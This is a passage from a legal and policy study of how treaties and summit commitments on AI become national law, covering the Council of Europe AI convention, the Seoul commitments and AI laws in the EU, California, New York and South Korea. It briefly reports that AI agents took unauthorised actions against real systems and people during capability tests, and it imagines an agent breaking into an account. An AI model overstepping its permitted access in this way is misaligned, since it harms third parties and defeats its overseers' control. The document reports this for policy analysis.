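India is also a federation, but unlike Canada's parliament, its national parliament can make any law needed to implement a treaty, even on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. Article 253 of the constitution grants this power, which also covers decisions made at international conferences. The preamble to the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, for example, refers to the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm, whose declaration was not a treaty. A summit declaration on AI could perhaps support a national law in the same way.

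Despite this wide power, India was slow to make a law on chemical weapons. It signed the Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in September 1996. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Act in August 2000, more than three years after the treaty began to bind India. The act was still not in force in October 2003, when India's delegation threatened to block the OPCW's action plan on national laws. The government brought it into force in July 2005.

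India was acting on other parts of the treaty in those years. It declared a stockpile of more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 1997 and had destroyed all of it by 2009. The government owned the stockpile and could order its destruction without a new law, but it needed an act to create offences for private people. Three general elections between 1996 and 1999 may also have delayed the bill, though they don't explain the five years after it passed. Under a treaty on AI, a government could similarly limit its own laboratories soon but take years to make rules for private developers.

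Indian courts have sometimes acted when parliament had not. In *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan* (1997), the Supreme Court drew on the UN convention on discrimination against women to write binding guidelines on sexual harassment at work, which applied until parliament passed an act in 2013. The judges could do this because the Indian constitution already protected equality and dignity. They would find it much harder to require a licence for AI training runs, and they could not create a criminal offence.

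### Nigeria's section 12 and Kenya's 2010 constitution

Nigeria's 1999 constitution states the dualist rule explicitly. Under section 12, a treaty has the force of law only to the extent that the National Assembly has enacted it. The Assembly can also enact treaties on subjects outside its exclusive powers, but then a majority of the state legislatures, at least 19 of 36, must approve the bill before the president can sign it.

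Nigeria's leading case is *Abacha v. Fawehinmi*. In January 1996 security officers arrested Gani Fawehinmi, a lawyer and critic of the military ruler Sani Abacha, without a warrant. Fawehinmi relied on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty Nigeria had made a statute in 1983. In 2000 the Supreme Court confirmed the dualist rule that a treaty needs legislation to take effect in domestic law. It held that judges must apply the Charter because Nigeria had enacted it, and that the Charter would normally prevail over a conflicting ordinary statute. The Charter still ranked below the constitution, and the legislature could repeal it.

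Without that kind of statute, the process can be slow, as it was for children's rights. Nigeria ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1991, and the National Assembly passed a Child's Rights Act in 2003. Because the subject belongs largely to the states, each had to adopt its own law, and several northern states still had none in 2020. An AI act might avoid this problem if judges treated it as a law on interstate or foreign commerce, which the National Assembly controls. The more it dealt with schools, hospitals or local businesses, the more likely it would be that states had to adopt their own laws.

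Nigeria has made an exception to section 12 for labour treaties. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 2011 lets the National Industrial Court apply those that Nigeria has ratified, even if the National Assembly has not enacted them. A country can therefore relax the dualist rule for one subject and keep it for the rest.

Kenya used to follow the British rule, but Article 2(6) of its 2010 constitution makes any treaty that Kenya has ratified part of Kenyan law. Within weeks, in a case about jailing a debtor, a High Court judge cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids imprisonment merely for failing to meet a contractual obligation. A 2012 act then required the National Assembly to approve treaties before ratification. Like other monist states, Kenya would still need a statute to license training runs or punish unlicensed ones.

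### Whether dualism weakens implementation

Dualist states are a minority. Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg recorded the rules of about a hundred countries from 1815 to 2013 in *International Law in National Legal Systems* (2015). In most of these countries, courts can apply at least some ratified treaties without a statute. The dualist states are mostly Britain and its former colonies, plus a few others such as the Nordic states.

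Verdier and Versteeg also found that countries whose courts apply treaties directly usually require parliament to approve important ones before ratification. Dualist countries traditionally left ratification to the government, since parliament would vote later on the statute implementing the treaty. A parliament that refuses before ratification keeps the country from taking on the duty, but if a dualist parliament refuses afterwards, the country is already bound and will be in breach.

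The data describe constitutional rules, so they cannot show which system carries out treaties better. The dates of four chemical weapons laws suggest that the type of system matters less than how governments use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention began to bind all four states on 29 April 1997.

| State | System | Implementing act passed | Compared with the date the treaty became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
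| Canada | Dualist | 1995 | More than a year before |
| Britain | Dualist | April 1996 | Nearly 13 months before |
| United States | Some treaties apply directly | October 1998 | Almost 18 months after |
| India | Dualist | August 2000 | 40 months after |

Four countries are too few to show much, but larger comparisons are confounded by other differences between states. The Convention's parties in Eastern Europe all have complete minimum laws, and most of their constitutions let courts apply treaties directly. But many were also joining the EU or hoping to, which gave them a separate reason to rewrite their laws. Many small island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific are dualist, and they have few lawyers to draft bills, so a simple comparison would attribute to dualism the effects of their small size. Sloss's finding that a state's classification does not predict how its judges treat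 private rights also suggests caution about crediting or faulting the classification itself. Dualism probably causes some delay, though less where every state needs a statute anyway.

### Legislating before ratifying

The best argument for dualism is that the people's representatives should consent to the laws that bind them. That consent matters a great deal for AI safety because a treaty might lead to prison sentences and let officials inspect private property. Parliament can also adapt a vague treaty clause to the country's existing courts and agencies. But dualism lets a government take credit abroad for a promise that no one can enforce at home. It can also weaken the consent it is meant to protect, because members of parliament who vote on a bill after ratification know that rejecting it would put the country in breach.

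Passing the law before ratifying the treaty meets both concerns. Parliament can change or reject the bill without breaking any promise, and the law is already in place when the treaty becomes binding. Britain and Australia normally do this, and a monist state can do the same.

Legislating before ratification has drawbacks. If every country waits for its own parliament, a treaty that needs many ratifications will enter into force later. A parliament may also hesitate to restrict its own developers before it knows whether their foreign competitors will face the same limits. It can address the second problem by passing the act in advance and delaying its start. If ministers control the start date, as they did in India, the act may not take effect for years. An AI statute could avoid this by taking effect automatically on the day the treaty enters into force for the country.

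## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Many governments could join the Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, without passing a new law, so they hardly need to choose between legislating before and after ratification. The treaty covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated it with eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is still not in force more than two years later.

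### One ratification out of five

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania, the latest signatory, signed a month later.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. All 27 EU countries are members, but they will not ratify separately. Their governments decided in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should become a party. The three ratifications must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members.

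| Group | Could sign | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Other states that negotiated the treaty | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some websites wrongly describe the treaty as in force. A Council of Europe leaflet may add to the confusion by referring to "a global framework in place". It also counts all G7 members among the signatories, although France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

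The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, 31 months after signature. That would not be unusually slow. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, including three from member states, took the same time to enter into force in July 2004.

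### Existing laws can be enough

Article 1 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party can meet this obligation with existing laws or new ones, and can also rely on official guidance, court decisions or non-binding measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but government lawyers will probably consult it first.

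The Chemical Weapons Convention requires penal legislation, and the OPCW can check each state's laws against a list of seven measures. Nobody could do the same for the Council of Europe's AI convention, because one state might pass an AI act while another sent a circular to its ministries, and both could say they had complied.

Relying on existing law is sensible for some of the treaty's subjects. Article 10 requires measures against discrimination, and an employer whose hiring program rejects women may already be breaking an equality law that doesn't mention AI. A second ban would add little. But few countries have an older law that requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a government that only maintains its existing law may have no such requirement.

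### The choice over private companies

Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must follow the whole treaty. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's main duties (Chapters II to VI) to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that a party must do more than acknowledge the risks. However, the party need not pass a law, and its measures may be voluntary. Parties can change their declarations at any time.

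Only three signatories have made such declarations so far. Norway's is the broadest, because Norway commits without conditions to applying Chapters II to VI to private companies.

The EU also chose to apply these chapters, but within limits. Its declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. On its face, this leaves out a company that trains a model in Europe but has not yet released or used it there, although the treaty covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. The EU promises to apply the treaty's duties "through the implementation of" its AI Act, adding that other EU laws may contribute. This ties companies' duties under the treaty to their existing duties under EU law. If another party to the treaty complained about a European company, the EU could answer that the company had complied with the act.

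Ukraine chose the second option. In almost the same words as the treaty, it promised to take other appropriate measures towards private entities, consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. It did not name a law, an agency or a date. It might satisfy the declaration by passing a strict AI act or by asking companies to sign a code of conduct. Ukraine also declared that the treaty will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

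The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to say how they will apply the treaty to companies, so nobody yet knows how much it will require of companies in Britain, Japan or the United States.

### Exclusions for security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights treaties. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, and neither does the Council of Europe's founding statute. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty applies to the civilian ones.

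The research exclusion matters more for frontier developers. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trains a model and tests it on isolated computers would ordinarily be outside the treaty, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. The text also leaves unclear whether a model used only by its developer's staff has been made available, so a company could run a powerful model internally without clearly coming under the treaty.

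The treaty would probably cover some tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers, of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. If an agent breaks into someone's account during a test, the break-in affects that person's privacy, so the exclusion should not apply. But a regulator would usually learn of it only afterwards, because the treaty doesn't require developers to announce their tests.

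Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that emerge in research. The research exclusion does not remove this duty, which could be useful if one government learned of a dangerous ability before others did. However, each government decides what is appropriate to share.

### Remedies and risk assessments

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide that a woman should lose her benefits. Under Article 14, the state must have measures that give her enough information to contest the decision and let her complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards. According to the Council of Europe's explanation, these should include human oversight, such as a person reviewing the decision. These specific duties apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and each state decides what counts as significant. The general duty to provide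 remedies goes no further than the state's other international obligations.

The woman would probably also need a national law, even in a monist state such as Switzerland, because the articles do not set a procedure or a deadline.

Articles 14 and 15 also suit decisions about individuals better than large accidents. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would have no automated decision to contest. They might also struggle to show a "violation of human rights", because courts usually apply that term to what states do or fail to prevent.

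Article 16 comes closest to a safety rule for powerful models. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. The Council of Europe suggests that testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. But Article 16 doesn't specify which dangers to test for, who sees the results or what happens if a system fails.

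Parties must also assess whether they need to ban uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

### Oversight, reporting and amendment

Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance. The body must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This is more demanding than the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on National Authorities. But a state can give the work to an existing office. A data protection agency, for example, would know a lot about personal records but perhaps very little about testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

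International supervision is weaker. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, in a format the conference will choose. The conference has no inspectors and no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty has no clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, as Belgium did with Senegal under the torture convention. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

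Voting in the conference could also cause a dispute. The Council of the European Union wants 27 votes for the EU, one for each of its member states. If the treaty entered into force with only five parties, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The other parties could block this, because the conference must adopt its rules by consensus. The EU's fallback is to let its member states join the treaty alongside it.

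The treaty will be slow to change because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Changes to the chemical weapons schedules, by contrast, bind all parties without ratification. Slow amendment does less harm to the AI treaty than it would to the chemical weapons treaty, because the AI treaty has no technical lists that could go out of date. But the parties also have no quick way to add something like a compute threshold. The drafters expected major changes to take the form of separate protocols, which would probably need their own round of ratifications.

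### Implementation through the EU's AI Act

The EU had its main implementing law, the AI Act, before the treaty opened for signature. The Council of the European Union decided that the EU would carry out the treaty "exclusively" through the act and other relevant EU law, on subjects such as data protection, discrimination, product safety and political advertising. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) describes the treaty as an international baseline and EU law as already more protective.

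The EU therefore avoided the delay between ratification and legislation that put the United States in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the same reason, ratifying the AI treaty changed almost nothing for companies in Europe.

The AI Act does not cover everything the treaty does. Its requirements on documentation, human oversight and accuracy mostly apply to systems it classes as high-risk. It requires assessments of the effects on fundamental rights for certain uses by public authorities and providers of public services. If a system outside these groups harms someone's rights, the EU has to rely on data protection law or another older law.

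The act also excludes systems used solely for national security, which the EU leaves to its member states. Those states will not have to report to the conference on such systems because they are not parties to the treaty, and the treaty's own exclusion would exempt them even if they were.

On 16 June 2026, a month after the EU ratified the treaty, the European Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The EU had promised to apply the treaty to companies in large part through these obligations. Yet the delay does not clearly conflict with the treaty, which is not in force and sets no date for national measures. The Parliament had argued in its recommendation that ratification would anchor the AI Act in a binding international framework, but a treaty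 with more exact duties would have anchored it more firmly.

### What the treaty adds for the most capable models

The treaty defines an AI system broadly enough to include a chatbot built on a frontier model, but it contains no duties aimed at general-purpose models. It sets no compute threshold and does not require licences, accident reports or penalties. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but the treaty did not require the EU to adopt them.

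Other signatories have much less law to build on. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU and five other signatories (Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and Switzerland). Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluated models lacked the power to act on what it found. The data run to July 2026, before any of the five states had ratified the treaty, so they cannot show its effect, only how much a stricter treaty would have required these states to change.

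Britain could probably ratify without closing this gap. Its business secretary has rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. The government could still declare that it was taking "other appropriate measures" and cite the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests. Other parties might find that inadequate, but the explanatory report allows voluntary measures.

A government that wanted a frontier AI law could use the treaty to argue for one, starting with the testing clause in Article 16. In a passage on safeguards for people affected by AI decisions, the Council of Europe's explanatory report also mentions using, where appropriate, operational limits that an AI system cannot override. Many safety researchers want something similar for the most capable models, but the treaty itself does not require such limits. The European Parliament notes that the treaty does not explicitly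 require human oversight either.

### Flexibility and membership

Critics pointed to the treaty's weak enforcement when it opened for signature. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, who thought the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit its effect. It also cites Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who considered the treaty not especially binding because states could opt in. He slightly overstates the point, since every party must do something about the risks that companies create. But if a voluntary code can satisfy that duty, he is right that the treaty does not constrain a government much.

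Reiners added that, because of the national security exception, the convention would not cover Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The separate exclusion for national defence would probably have the same effect on its own.

The main defence of the treaty's flexibility is that states with very different laws had to be able to join. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. Press reports at the time described an American effort, opposed by the EU, to leave private companies out entirely. Article 3(1)(b) looks like a compromise.

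The treaty makes a similar concession to federal states. They may limit their duties to what their constitutions let the central government do, and need only encourage their states or provinces to do the rest. The Council of Europe says the clause is meant to include as many countries as possible. The clause would spare Canada the problem it had with labour conventions, but it could also leave provincial rules on AI unchanged.

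The flexibility may well have helped win signatures from outside Europe. Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, home to most frontier developers, have signed. But none of the five has ratified, and the other six non-member states that negotiated the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed. Schwab and colleagues note that no state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part in the negotiations. States that did not take part can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.

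The Convention on Cybercrime suggests that a Council of Europe treaty can demand much more and still attract members outside Europe. It requires parties to make specific acts crimes, such as breaking into computers, and to give their police specific powers. The United States and Japan ratified it, and it now has some 80 parties, though reaching that number took more than twenty years. Frontier AI is a harder subject, because governments already wanted to prosecute hackers and no major industry stood to lose. Even so, governments outside Europe accepted exact duties when they wanted the same laws at home.

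## The Seoul commitments and the AI laws that followed

Frontier developers had already made more specific promises than the Council of Europe's treaty would require of them. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily agreed to assess their models for severe risks, set limits on those risks, and stop if they could not stay within the limits. The EU, California, New York and South Korea now have laws that cover some of these commitments, but only the EU has written the promise to stop into law, and only in part.

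### What companies and governments promised

The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
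- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so;
- assign people and money to the work;
- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, leaving out sensitive details that it could share with governments instead.

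The text leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider has to agree that a risk is too high. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes promises of this kind as "if-then commitments", because a model that reaches a certain level of ability triggers a certain response. The companies at Seoul agreed to have such rules without agreeing on the level or the response.

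In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on developers but did not commit any state to pass a law.

The Seoul summit produced two main government texts, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the leaders' declaration, ten countries and the EU only took note of the companies' commitments. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went slightly further by recognising their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This is the closest either the Bletchley or the Seoul summit came to promising legislation. China, which had signed at Bletchley,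 signed neither Seoul text.

The ministers also hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. They singled out models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Their statement cites the chemical and biological weapons treaties and Resolution 1540, but it does not include the duty in those texts to pass national laws. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

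### How far companies kept their promises

By May 2024, there was already reason to doubt that developers would keep voluntary commitments. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April report that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute the promised access.

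Publishing a framework was the easiest Seoul promise to check. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had not published a framework nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The others were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

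Several of the companies that did publish left things out. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group concluded that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

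Companies scored especially low on the Seoul promises about thresholds and stopping. Most defined their thresholds in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as an acceptable success rate for attempts to get around them. On stopping, four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI said it would halt development at a critical level of ability but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic and OpenAI also had clauses that let them take competitors' behaviour into account, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

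These scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company can ignore a strict framework or behave better than a vague one requires. The comparison with nuclear power is also harsh for such a young industry. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted all the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks would score 51%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

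Some promises then became weaker. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with a version it presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

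In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a review panel's grades for AI companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

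It is debatable whether these changes broke the Seoul commitments, because the text allows a company to revise its approach and explain why. A company that has not pledged to pause can still hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, describes this as consistent with the commitments. It adds that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have chosen differently.

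### Four laws compared

The table sets out the basic terms of the four laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Who is covered | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
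| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as in California | The attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
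| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | Companies whose AI systems took at least 10^26 operations to train and meet further criteria | The Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

No fine for breaking these safety duties appears to have been made public under any of the four laws. That is unsurprising in New York, where the act has not taken effect, and in South Korea, where the government has suspended fines. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers only since 2 August 2026.

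The maximum fines differ widely. California's full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue. South Korea's is so small that only the publicity would matter to a frontier developer.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

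Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

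The article barely explains how to do any of this. The Commission published the details in July 2025 in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. A company that signs the code must send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. It must also use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone suitable. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health.

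Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it can demonstrate compliance another way.

The code also has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European technical standard can create that presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity, which could have extended it to companies that had not signed, but the EU removed this power in its 2026 package of changes to the act. The package also delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the main duties in Article 55.

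### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, follows the Seoul commitments more closely than the EU's does. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only its own staff use. The law protects employees who warn the authorities.

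SB 53 is unusual because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a duty, but only while the promise stays in the framework. The company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with a strict framework therefore takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

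Within weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general did not announce a case. If there had been one, a court would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by its own rules, which shows the problem with vague frameworks.

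New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with stronger terms, including fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended act resembles California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California usually requires. But CSIS notes that the final text lacks the whistleblower protection that an earlier version contained. Congress could still override both states' laws.

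California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators also dropped it. A company need only disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires one, so this part of the American model may not be settled.

### South Korea

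South Korea hosted the 2024 summit, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months later, on 26 December. Much of the act supports the AI industry. Its safety rules require companies with the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry.

The duties are binding but hard to enforce. If a company skips a risk assessment, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can impose a fine only if the company disobeys. The act does not require companies to publish a framework, and it does not name particular catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

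Schwab and colleagues found no channel in the act or its main decree for reporting serious incidents, though a draft rule that might add one was open for consultation in the summer of 2026. They are inconsistent about whether South Korea legally requires developers to evaluate their models, counting one article of the act as a binding evaluation duty but also stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one. That article concerns testing and certification, which companies need only make an effort to obtain for high-impact systems. The EU is therefore probably the only jurisdiction with a binding evaluation duty, if evaluation means testing a model and not just assessing its risks.

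### Which promises became law

The table compares the main Seoul promises with the four laws. California and New York share a column because their final texts are so similar.

| Seoul promise | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Code: send it to the AI Office, and publish a summary if necessary | Yes | No |
| Assess severe risks | Yes | Yes, by the method in the company's framework | Yes |
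| Set risk thresholds | Code: yes, chosen by the company | Yes, chosen by the company | No |
| Reduce the risks | Yes | Yes, by the method in the company's framework | Yes |
| Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Code: yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
| Explain changes to the framework | Code: to the AI Office | Yes, in public | No |

"Code" marks a duty that the EU's Code of Practice spells out for companies that sign it.

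Legislators tried more than once to enact the promise not to deploy. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release the next year as part of the RAISE Act, but amendments later removed it. CSIS says such clauses disappeared because of industry opposition and concern that they were too prescriptive.

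Europe has preserved the promise best. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they have to justify their choice to the AI Office. Separately, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even if the provider has not signed the code. The Commission would normally use this power after a model was on the market, so it is no substitute for a rule against releasing the model.

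California may enforce the promise indirectly. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain threshold and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general could sue. Such a case is less likely now that companies are retreating from pledges to pause, because a company that has removed the pledge from its framework can no longer break it.

Older laws can sometimes stop a release for other reasons. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The order shows that a government can restrict a model quickly when it has the legal power. But the order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could have kept using a dangerous model.

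### Whether the commitments led to the laws

Article 55 of the EU AI Act cannot be a result of the Seoul commitments, because it was written before companies made them. EU negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and the member states' governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul commitments.

California's record is similar. SB 1047 already required developers to write a safety protocol when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. South Korean legislators had also been working on AI bills for years, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved one in early 2023. The final act combined 19 bills, according to the OECD. The summit may have helped the act pass, but work on it had already begun.

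Companies had already begun publishing safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says that the commitments drew on these three documents. METR, an American group that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that all three set conditions for halting development. The promise to halt, which later disappeared from American bills, was therefore at least as much the companies' idea as any government's.

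But governments had some influence on the companies too. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that, before the Bletchley summit, Britain asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic published its policy only weeks before the summit.

CSIS compared nine texts: the Seoul commitments, the EU code, six American state bills and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. It concluded that they developed together, because the same few companies and experts worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped lead the code's work on transparency and helped write the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The threshold of 10^26 operations in several state bills came from President Biden's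 2023 executive order, not from Seoul.

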